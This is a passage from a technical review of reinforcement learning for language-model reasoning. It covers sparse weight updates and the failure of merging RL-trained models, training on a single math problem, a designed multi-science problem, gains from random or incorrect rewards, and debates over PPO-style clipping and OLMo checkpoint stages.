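Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on DeepMath for 200 steps with PiSSA and LoRA, at ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates. They also ran a smaller test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. PiSSA gave no clear improvement over LoRA, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier. The lack of improvement fits the theory, but the collapses could have another cause. PiSSA's A and B both start with large entries, so the same small step in either one can change their product more than it would in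 LoRA, where B starts at zero.

TinyLoRA works only within the principal directions, which the theory says reinforcement learning avoids, yet in experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues 16 parameters were enough to raise a Qwen model's sampled scores considerably. Full fine-tuning may usually avoid the principal directions, but a model can evidently improve a good deal through changes within them.

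### Shared positions without a shared direction

Even if two runs change the same weights, one may raise a weight that the other lowers. Wu and colleagues found little agreement in the direction of change. They studied model merging, which combines separately trained models without further training. The simplest method subtracts the base model's weights from each trained model's weights, averages the differences, and adds the average to the base.

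When Wu and colleagues merged two 7B models trained with SFT, the merged model scored higher on GSM8K than the average of the two. When they merged two 7B models trained with reinforcement learning, every standard method they tried produced a model that scored below the average of the two. The cosine similarity between the two reinforcement learning updates was close to zero in nearly every layer, both for this pair and for a pair of 1.5B models. They conclude that separate runs find different "shortcuts" instead of converging on shared directions.

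Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, describe updates as highly consistent between runs. The two measurements are compatible, because Zhu and colleagues' evidence supports a shared set of positions where changes become visible, while Wu and colleagues' is evidence against a shared overall direction of change. For example, the updates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights, but their cosine similarity is zero.

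A cosine similarity near zero doesn't prove that two runs learned different things. Two random updates with millions of entries are almost always nearly at right angles, and much of an update comes from the random sampling of rollouts. Cai and colleagues found that the largest direction in one update held only about 4% of its energy. If two runs shared a component of that size and nothing else, their cosine similarity would be 0.04, even if that component produced most of the improvement in performance. The failed merges are better evidence of a conflict, but they involve only a few models, and Wu and colleagues reduced the damage with a merging method that protects the weights to which each model is most sensitive.

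### A sparse update can still take billions of bits

Even a list of which weights changed, without their new values, is a large amount of data. Identifying one of the C(n, k) possible sets of k weights out of n takes about n × H(k/n) bits, where H is the binary entropy. For an arbitrary 20% of seven billion weights, that is

7,000,000,000 × 0.722 ≈ 5 billion bits,

or about 630 megabytes. This covers only the positions. If each of the 1.4 billion weights had moved to one of the two neighboring bf16 values, recording the direction would take at least another 1.4 billion bits. The rewards in the Thinking Machines run on MATH supplied at most 320,000 bits, about one sixteen-thousandth of the cost of the positions alone.

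The figure of five billion assumes that the positions of the changed weights are arbitrary, but they are partly predictable, so the list could be shorter. How much shorter depends on what its recipient already knows. Given the overlap between runs that Zhu and colleagues measured, knowing which weights one earlier run changed would shorten the list for a new run by only about 8%. Knowing the sizes of the base model's weights and the results of more runs could shorten it further. Someone who could repeat the training exactly could work out the changes from the rewards, without a list.

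Large training systems often generate rollouts on separate machines, which need fresh weights as training proceeds. Miahi and Belilovsky's method sends these machines only the bf16 values that have changed, along with their positions, in compressed form. The receiving machine reconstructs the new weights exactly. For a 7B model, one such patch takes about 140 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full weights. In a live system with a lower learning rate, the patches averaged 108 megabytes.

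A 140-megabyte patch for a single update of the weights is still 1.1 billion bits. Each step in their main experiments used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, so pass-or-fail rewards would have supplied at most 512 bits. The patch is about two million times larger because it records the effect of those rewards on tens of millions of weights, together with the randomness of the rollouts. Sending one patch per step for 400 steps would take 56 gigabytes, four times the size of the model.

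## Training on a single problem

If a model needs only a few bits from its rewards, it may need very few training problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one mathematics problem and raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

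### One problem, 128 copies

Wang and colleagues drew the 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. They trained the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps, recorded its accuracy on each problem in each pass through the data, and ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied. They then trained on single problems from the list. Each batch held 128 copies of the same problem, the model wrote eight responses to each copy, and GRPO updated the weights as usual.

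| Training problems | MATH-500 | Average of six math tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Top-ranked problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| 13th-ranked problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Both of these | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| All 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Training on the 7,500 problems of MATH gave an average of 36.7%. Differences of a point or so mean little because the researchers saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on these same six tests. The untrained model's score also depends on details. The same base model scored 39.6% on MATH-500 when the training software saved its weights in 32 bits instead of bf16.

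The ranking was unnecessary. Wang and colleagues trained on 14 problems one at a time, and 12 of them, including some ranked near the bottom, raised the MATH-500 score by at least 28 points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points. The first had a wrong answer key and the second was too hard, and the model almost never earned a reward on either. Training on one problem also improved accuracy in other subjects. For example, the 13th-ranked problem is about a circle and a line, but training on it raised algebra accuracy from 37.1% to 89.5%.

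### The sail problem

In the top-ranked problem, the pressure P of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area A and to the cube of the wind's speed V. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, and the model has to find the speed that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. With P = kAV³, the first case gives k = 4/(2 × 8³) = 1/256. The second gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.70, but the answer key has 12.8.

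The base model could already do nearly all of this. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% were 12.8, the answer in the key. Correcting the key to 12.7 barely changed the result of training. When the researchers shortened the problem to calculating the cube root of 2,048, the six-test average reached only 30.0%, compared with 35.0% for the full problem. They suggest that the longer problem allows more varied solutions.

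### Improvement after the problem is solved

The model had learned to solve the sail problem almost every time before step 100, but its average on the six tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When the model was trained on the 13th-ranked problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement "post-saturation generalization".

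Some of the smaller gain may come from picking the best checkpoint. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) defines the gain after saturation as the best later score minus the score at saturation, and noise alone can make that difference positive. Noise is unlikely to account for 9.9 points.

After about 1,400 steps, the model's responses to the sail problem began to mix correct calculations with long stretches of multilingual gibberish. Its responses to test problems remained readable, and at step 1,860 it scored 74% on MATH-500.

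GRPO gets no gradient from a group in which all eight responses are right. Wang and colleagues point to the entropy bonus, a term in their training objective that favors spreading probability over more tokens, to explain why training continues anyway. The bonus keeps the responses varied enough that a few still fail, and a lone failure in a group gets a large negative advantage.

Their measurements support this explanation. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling more randomly during training added another 0.8. They conjecture that the bonus pushes the model to try new ways of writing solutions, while training on the solved problem penalizes those that lead to wrong answers, but they leave a rigorous test to later work.

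*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes restoring the signal more directly, by constructing wrong rollouts for problems the model always solves. In a preliminary experiment, accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 22.1% to 32.7% in 80 steps.

### Which parts of the training matter

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the training objective and changed the answer key for the sail problem. The table gives the best MATH-500 score from each run.

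| Terms in the training objective | Answer key | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 39.8% |
| Policy gradient | 12.8 | 71.8% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay | 12.8 | 71.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL penalty | 12.8 | 70.8% |
| All of these and the entropy bonus | 12.8 | 74.8% |
| All of these and the entropy bonus | 12.7 | 73.4% |
| All of these and the entropy bonus | 4 | 57.0% |
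| All of these and the entropy bonus | 929725 | 64.4% |
| Entropy bonus only | – | 63.4% |

The policy gradient, the part of the loss that depends on the rewards, produced most of the improvement on its own. Weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, made no real difference. The result therefore differs from grokking, which depends heavily on weight decay and in which a network memorizes its training data long before it begins to generalize.

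The entropy bonus alone raised the score to 63.4% in 20 steps, without any reward. Continuing with only the bonus made the outputs random, and accuracy fell to zero. Using 929725 as the answer key gave a similar score because the model never guessed that number, so only the entropy bonus affected training. Using 4 as the key gave a lower score than no reward, because the model could learn to produce that answer. Rewarding the right answer, or one close to it, raised the score about 10 points more than the entropy bonus alone.

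### How much of the gain is format

In another run, the reward was 1 whenever the software could find a final answer in the response, whether or not it was right. Training on the sail problem with this format reward gave 65.4% on MATH-500 and an average of 29.2%. It produced 80% of the correctness reward's gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of its gain in the average. The shares were similar with all 1,209 problems (77% and 61%), so learning the format accounts for a large part of the gain from ordinary training too.

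Training did more than teach the model to mark answers it had already found. When a second language model checked whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost the same as its official score. A larger problem was repetition, which ended about 40% of the untrained model's MATH-500 responses and could prevent it from giving any answer. By step 60, 97.4% of the model's responses contained a marked final answer, and accuracy was already 69.8%.

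A prompt can produce much of this improvement without changing any weights. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a solution written by the model at the start of the prompt. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training on the problem. The 1.5B model benefited less, reaching 59.0%, compared with 72.8% after training.

Training on several of the single problems raised the MATH-500 score only to about 64–66%, no higher than training with the format reward did. Training on the sail problem added 7.4 points on MATH-500 beyond the format reward, and 5.8 points on average. These gains are smaller than the total gains, but they are better evidence that training on one problem can improve reasoning.

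### Counting the rewards

A model trained on one problem can receive more than one bit, because every rollout earns a reward. Each step has 128 × 8 = 1,024 rollouts, so the model received about 1.58 million rewards in the 1,540 steps on the sail problem. Those rewards carry at most 1.58 million bits, nearly five times the limit for the Thinking Machines run on MATH.

The limit falls as the pass rate nears 100%. The table applies the entropy formula to one step of 1,024 rollouts and also gives the expected number of groups that produce a policy gradient.

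| Pass rate | Maximum bits per step | Groups with a gradient, of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% (at the start) | 345 | 52 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 127 |
| 99% | 83 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 12 | 1 |

If the first 100 steps each supplied the full 1,024 bits and the other 1,440 had a pass rate of 99.9%, the total would be about 120,000 bits, less than a tenth of the original limit. The weights can still change a lot during the later steps, because the entropy bonus has a gradient even when every response is right. If the optimizer is Adam, a weaker gradient also doesn't necessarily mean smaller weight updates.

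Even 120,000 bits is far more than the model learned from outside. All the rewards depend on the same correct answer, so that answer is the only outside information they can carry. The base model already gave it about one time in 16, so a code based on the model's own guesses could specify it in about log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

A message that let someone else reproduce the trained model would also have to identify the problem, which takes log₂ 1,209 ≈ 10.2 bits, and the best of about 100 checkpoints, which takes at most 6.6 more. The total is about 21 bits, a tenth of the size of the 13-parameter adapter. As before, this assumes the recipient has the base model and the list of problems and can repeat the run exactly.

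The 1.58 million rewards were still useful because they showed the optimizer which of the model's responses led to 12.8. But this information describes the model's behavior, and anyone with the model and the answer could generate it. One-problem training therefore uses very little outside information, but it doesn't save computation. Wang and colleagues note that it may need more than ordinary training.

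### One designed problem for several sciences

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a single problem that would also help in other subjects when a model was trained on it, an approach they call polymath learning. They asked several strong models to write problems combining physics, chemistry and biology, and collected about 500. They then had another model list the mathematical skills each problem required, and chose the problem with the broadest range of skills.

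It describes a piece of DNA with 11 base pairs and asks how many photons of a given wavelength are needed to break all its hydrogen bonds. The solver has to count the 30 bonds, find the energy of each, and divide the total by the energy of one photon. The answer key has 2, which is slightly wrong. Breaking the bonds takes 9.963 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and two photons supply only 9.939 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the correct answer is 3. As with the sail problem, a small error in the key evidently didn't prevent a large gain.

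Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on this problem for 140 steps with 2,048 rollouts each, or about 287,000 in total. The last column below is the average over eight subject areas.

| Training data | Math | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| About 8,000 MATH problems | 37.2% | 12.8% | 10.0% | 31.4% | 19.5% |
| Designed problem | 38.3% | 20.6% | 15.7% | 54.2% | 30.8% |

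Training on the designed problem also gave better overall results in three repeated runs, although the MATH problems gave a slightly higher score on MATH-500 (73.0% versus 71.7%).

Most of the biology questions are multiple choice, and the untrained model's score of 5% is worse than guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The rise to 54% therefore does not mean that the model learned biology from a question about DNA. Results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, show how much larger such failures can make the gain look. On a sample of its questions, the score rose from 4.7% to 38.4%. On the full test, Li and colleagues report 30.3% before training and 37.6% after. The trained scores are close, but the gain is 34 points on the sample and 7 on the full test.

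Seven points is still more than the 1.4 points gained on the full test from the MATH problems. But the scientific content explains little of the advantage. When Li and colleagues replaced the DNA and photons in the designed problem with abstract symbols, training on that version gave an average of 29.4%, only 1.4 points lower. The problem seems to have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

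### Other models and the value of variety

Wang and colleagues trained five other models on the sail problem, which they had selected using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table gives averages over the six math tests.

| Model | Untrained | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
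| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 58% |

Training on one problem nearly matched training on the full set only for the two math-specialized base models. The Llama result is weak evidence either way, because even the full set added only 2.3 points and nearly all the Llama runs began to deteriorate before step 200.

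*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one-problem training more broadly, on ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. It added 26.0 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for ordinary training with correct answers. One-problem training consistently helped the Qwen models but often gave the others no gain. These runs lasted only about 100 steps, so they don't rule out slower improvement.

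Li and colleagues found the starkest contrast in OctoThinker-8B, a model built on Llama with extra pretraining for reasoning. Reinforcement learning on their designed problem raised its MATH-500 score only from 8.6% to 14.0%, whereas training on about 8,000 MATH problems raised it to 73.0%.

The model family may matter less than how well a model can already do the task. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles, using pass@k to measure each model's initial ability. They conclude that minimal training works mainly where that ability is already strong. On unfamiliar tasks it does not produce substantial learning, though training on a single problem can still help with the specific task the problem comes from. Ordinary training remained effective on unfamiliar tasks, raising scores on SynLogic, a set of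 synthetic puzzles, from 1.5% to 42.6% for Qwen and from 0.8% to 21.0% for Llama.

There is less evidence about how much variety a training set needs. *Forge* (2026), which trains models on hard optimization problems, concludes that the diversity of tasks matters more than the amount of data. But its models scored 53.6 on other kinds of tasks after training on ten tasks and 53.0 after training on three, a difference too small to settle the question.

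In Wang and colleagues' results, the benefit of more varied problems is clearer for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is not specialized in mathematics. Its average score was 15.0% after training on one problem, 16.5% with four, 21.0% with 16 and 22.0% with 1,209. Training on 16 problems gave 95% of the gain from training on 1,209.

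## Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Training on a single problem still rewards the model for correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) dropped this requirement. It rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for wrong answers in one experiment and by coin flip in another, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose by more than 20 points in both.

### Five rewards for the same model

The researchers trained the model with GRPO on problems from DeepScaleR, with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The runs differed only in the rule for giving a reward of 1 or 0. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training, and the table gives its gain after 300 steps.

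| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the known one | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the base model's most common one in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | the same, but using only problems where the most common answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a fair coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

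These figures are smoothed scores from the end of each run, not from the best checkpoint. However, their order depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the model trained on format scored 71.4%, ahead of the 65.0% for random rewards, but it lost about eight points in the second half of the run.

Shao and colleagues suggest two ways rewarding incorrect answers could help. Many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so a response that earns the reward may contain mostly sound reasoning. The response also has to end in an answer that the software can extract, so the incorrect reward is partly a format reward. The incorrect reward also carries some information about the correct answers, because the researchers needed those answers to find the problems with wrong labels.

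Of the five rewards, only the random one depends on neither the problem nor the response, so it provides no information about the correct answers.

Rewarding each response at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001, instead of 0.5, also raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With a probability of 0.001, the chance that a group of 16 responses contains any reward is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. Each batch had 64 groups, so on average only about one group per batch produced a gradient. With a probability of zero, no group produced a gradient, and the model didn't change.

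### Other models and a newer exam

The same rewards helped models outside the Qwen family much less. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models, including two versions of OLMo2-7B and four Llama models. The OLMo models stayed roughly flat with the format, incorrect and random rewards, and improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. The Llama models gained little from the three spurious rewards, and some got worse. Qwen2.5-7B, which is not specialized in mathematics, improved clearly with every reward except the random one.

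Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the result depends on the test. On the 2024 AIME, correct rewards added 15.3 points, while format, incorrect and random rewards each added about 10. On the 2025 AIME, correct rewards did clearly better than the other four, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The test has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is less than one and a half questions.

The 2025 exam came out after all the models in the study. The gains could therefore have shrunk because questions from earlier exams had leaked into the training data, while Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer questions are less like what the model learned in pretraining. In either case, what the spurious rewards brought out was much less useful on new problems.

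### Solving problems in Python without running it

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training might be strengthening, and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions. Before this training, the model did so in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, although it could not run the code. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, gave the program's output as 10.816653826391969, and concluded that the answer was 3√13. Both numbers are correct, and the model produced them by predicting text.

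The model was right in 60.9% of its responses with code and 28.0% of those without. (The paper also gives 29% and 35% for the second figure, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) With the format and incorrect rewards, the share of responses containing code reached about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly, to as much as 95.6%.

In the paper's breakdown by problem, this switch accounts for most of the gain from random rewards. After 150 training steps, the model solved 78 more of the 500 problems than before. On the 142 problems where it switched from an explanation in words to code, the number solved rose from 34 to 98, a gain of 64. On the 268 problems where it used code both times, it solved slightly fewer than before.

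Writing code helps only some models. Llama models and OLMo2-7B wrote no code. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its responses, but was right only 39.9% of the time with code, compared with 61.5% without it. When it improved, nearly all of the gain came from problems where it stopped writing code.

### Forcing and forbidding code

These comparisons don't show whether using code causes the better scores, because the model might use code more often on easier problems. To test this, the researchers made each model begin its response with a sentence saying it would use Python.

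| Model | MATH-500, usual prompt | MATH-500, forced to use Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

Forcing one sentence into Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. Training the model with a reward for including the word "python" led it to use code in more than 99% of its responses within 20 steps, and raised its score at least as much as the forced sentence did.

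The format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when responses had to avoid Python to earn it. With the same restriction, the incorrect reward still raised the model's MATH-500 score as much as before, although the gains on harder tests were smaller. Writing code therefore can't be the only useful habit. Rewarding responses for not repeating the same text more than ten times also improved the model.

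The researchers didn't ban code in the run with random rewards. Doing so would have changed what the run tests, because random rewards given only to responses without code would depend on the response. For random rewards, the evidence that code matters therefore comes from the breakdown by problem and the effect of the forced sentence.

Irrelevant text in the prompt can also push the model into a better mode. When Shao and colleagues filled the prompt with meaningless Latin placeholder text, the untrained model scored 68.8%, only two points less than after training on random rewards. Not every irrelevant prompt had this effect, but this model can evidently gain 20 points without learning any mathematics.

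### How clipping could favor common tokens

If a model is often right, most of its responses will be correct whether or not they receive a random reward, so the correctness of the rewarded responses doesn't explain why random rewards strengthen the model's good habits. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the expected advantage of every response is zero. If the advantage were all that mattered, the expected gradient would also be zero.

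Shao and colleagues traced a possible bias to clipping. Their software generated 1,024 responses at a time and then made eight updates, using 128 responses for each. By the later updates, the model's probabilities had moved away from those that produced the responses. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. For a response with advantage A, GRPO maximizes

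min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A],

where the clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, as in these experiments, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If A is positive and ρ is already above 1.2, the gradient is zero, so the optimizer has no reason to raise the token further. If A is negative and ρ is below 0.8, the gradient is zero again.

Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally on average, so the pushes cancel while the ratio of its new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes, so the probability tends to fall. Below 0.8, clipping removes the downward pushes, so the probability tends to rise.

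| Probability when the model wrote the response | Clipping pushes it up below | Clipping pushes it down above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.08 (impossible) |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

The common token never reaches its upper limit because no probability can exceed 1, so clipping can only push its probability up. Clipping starts to hold the rare token back once its probability has risen by 0.002. Over many updates, this could concentrate probability on what the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B that includes Python, which happens to help. The same bias would bring no improvement in a model whose usual outputs don't help.

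The rare token reaches its limit more easily, however. Its log-odds need to rise by only 0.18 to take its probability from 0.01 to 0.012, whereas a token's log-odds must fall by 1.25 to take its probability from 0.9 to 0.72. In practice, clipping would therefore act mainly by limiting increases in the probability of rare tokens, and common tokens would gain probability because the total must equal one.

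### Training without clipping

To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways. One was to delete it from the software. The other two each changed a different batch size so that the model made only one update per set of responses, in which case ρ equals 1 and clipping has no effect. With clipping, random rewards gave consistent gains and the average probability of the model's tokens rose. Without clipping, random rewards gave no meaningful improvement on average over several seeds.

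The averages don't show how much results varied between runs when the researchers deleted clipping from the software. Some of those runs reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per set of responses were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, which alone could explain why they changed so little.

The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and write that these gains don't reflect genuine improvements in capability. In the version published at the ICML conference, they also recommend that researchers use spurious rewards as a control when testing a new training method.

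In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues reject the clipping explanation. They repeated the experiment with the same model, data and main settings, and found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

They also derived a bound showing that, for these settings, the expected magnitude of the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times that of the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero and the correction need not. If every update combined a push of size 17 in a random direction with a push of size 1 in a constant direction, the constant pushes would typically outweigh the random ones in total after 17² = 289 updates. A run of a few hundred steps with eight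 updates each makes far more than that.

The runs without clipping are better evidence. They show at least that the model can improve without clipping, but they don't rule out that clipping makes improvement more likely, which is closer to what Shao and colleagues observed.

Chen and colleagues found that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable. The entropy of its responses fell steadily during training with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so increased confidence can't be the general explanation for the gains.

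### Stronger models and misassigned rewards

Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that learned to reason by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's output. Training it on random rewards without clipping raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the gradients exploded around step 150. With clipping, it improved by a comparable amount. Its responses had a limit of 8,192 tokens, so part of the gain may come from finishing more solutions within that limit. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, didn't achieve similar gains.

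The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. When the researchers replaced DeepScaleR with past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy drifted without much improvement. The Llama model and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, still improved steadily early in training.

To explain this, Chen and colleagues calculate how much less random rewards favor correct responses than true rewards do. Suppose n of the G responses in a group are correct. With true rewards, the correct responses' margins above the group's average would add up to n(1 − n/G). With coin flips the total is lower, and the researchers call the shortfall the damage. Its expected value is n(G − n)/G, and its variance is a quarter of that. The table applies these formulas to a group of 16 responses.

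| Correct responses | Wrong responses rewarded, on average | Correct responses not rewarded, on average | Expected damage | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1 | 7 | 1.75 | 0.44 |

The damage varies most when half the responses are correct, which fits the unstable training the researchers saw in models with about 50% accuracy. A model that is right 14 times out of 16 also has few wrong responses that could earn a reward by chance. Chen and colleagues argue that such a model is therefore more likely to improve.

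However, the expected damage exactly equals the score that true rewards would have given, so on average the coin flips give correct responses no advantage. The count can explain why random rewards harm a strong model less, but it doesn't explain why the model's accuracy should rise.

### Identical responses, different learners

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of the responses is enough to determine which models benefit. They used two published checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from after five billion tokens of mid-training, a stage with a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, including math word problems.

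The test problems were arithmetic word problems generated from templates, which makes it less likely that the model had memorized particular questions and answers. Each checkpoint first wrote a set of responses. The researchers then trained LoRA adapters for both checkpoints on both sets, with identical random rewards and initial adapter weights. They repeated each combination 16 times.

| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
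|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from each set of responses. Both checkpoints received the same responses and the same coin flips, so the same number of wrong responses earned a reward. Misassigned rewards may explain some of the difference between the two sets of responses, but not the difference between the two checkpoints.

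Clipping isn't necessary for these gains either. In an earlier series of 55 runs by Mao and colleagues, some models improved even though no token's probability changed enough to trigger clipping.

A calculation in the paper shows how pure noise can depend on the model. With fair coin flips the average gradient is zero, but its covariance is

Cov(g) = [(1 − 2^(1 − G)) / G] F,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, as in the three-gate theory. The random pushes are therefore largest in the directions that alter the model's outputs most, and these directions differ between models and between prompts. The formula covers the raw gradient, before the optimizer rescales it, and it doesn't predict whether the resulting changes will help or hurt.

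### Prompts that contain no problem

If the pushes depend on the prompt, the training prompts should matter even when the rewards are meaningless. Mao and colleagues tested this on the checkpoint after 50 billion tokens of mid-training, which started at 20.5% accuracy. In four of the five conditions, the prompt told the model to solve a math problem, show its reasoning and give the answer on a marked line. The table shows what the researchers put where the problem would go, and the accuracy on real problems after 500 steps.

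| Content of the training prompts | Runs | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy | Runs that gained over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and real problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 |
| Instruction and problems with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 |
| Instruction and unrelated questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 |

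Some runs improved greatly with the instruction, even though the prompt contained no solvable problem. Without the instruction, no run's score changed much, although the adapters' weights changed by a similar amount.

But the instruction didn't make the model better on average. In three of the four conditions that included it, the mean score fell below the starting score, and with real problems 15 of the 32 runs ended at 5% accuracy or lower. The instruction directed the random changes toward the way the model solves math problems, where they could greatly improve or harm its performance.

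*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison of math and general chat prompts for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards between 0 and 1. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, the model improved with 100 math problems. With 10,000 general chat prompts, it improved little on MATH and declined on AMC. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompts' subject because the number of prompts also differed.

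### Three stages, and the difference between mean and best

Mao and colleagues then trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints on the arithmetic problems, running each checkpoint four times with correct rewards and eight times with random ones. They describe three stages. Early in pretraining the model is "dormant", and neither reward helps. Later it is "receptive", and correct rewards work well while random ones do little. In mid-training it becomes "autodidactic", meaning it can improve without any feedback about correctness.

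| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best accuracy, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| Mid-training, 5 billion further tokens | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |
| Mid-training, 50 billion further tokens | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

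The first two stages are clear in the averages, but the third is much less so. At the checkpoint with the largest mean gain, four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four at 17.5% or below. The mean gain exceeded ten points at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints and was negative at four. Averaged over all 12, the gain was 3.7 points, compared with 37.5 points when only the best of the eight runs at each checkpoint is counted.

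Picking the best run requires grading the runs against the correct answers, so the experimenter who picks it supplies feedback that the rewards lacked. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of eight runs can add at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about those answers. Three bits are enough to make a small average improvement look large.

The researchers define "reachability" as the highest expected score that any permitted training procedure can achieve from a given checkpoint within a fixed budget, so it depends on the average across runs rather than the best run. The mean gain from random rewards gives an estimated lower limit on the improvement possible when the procedure may not use correct answers. The best run shows only that a high score is possible, and its score tends to rise with the number of runs.

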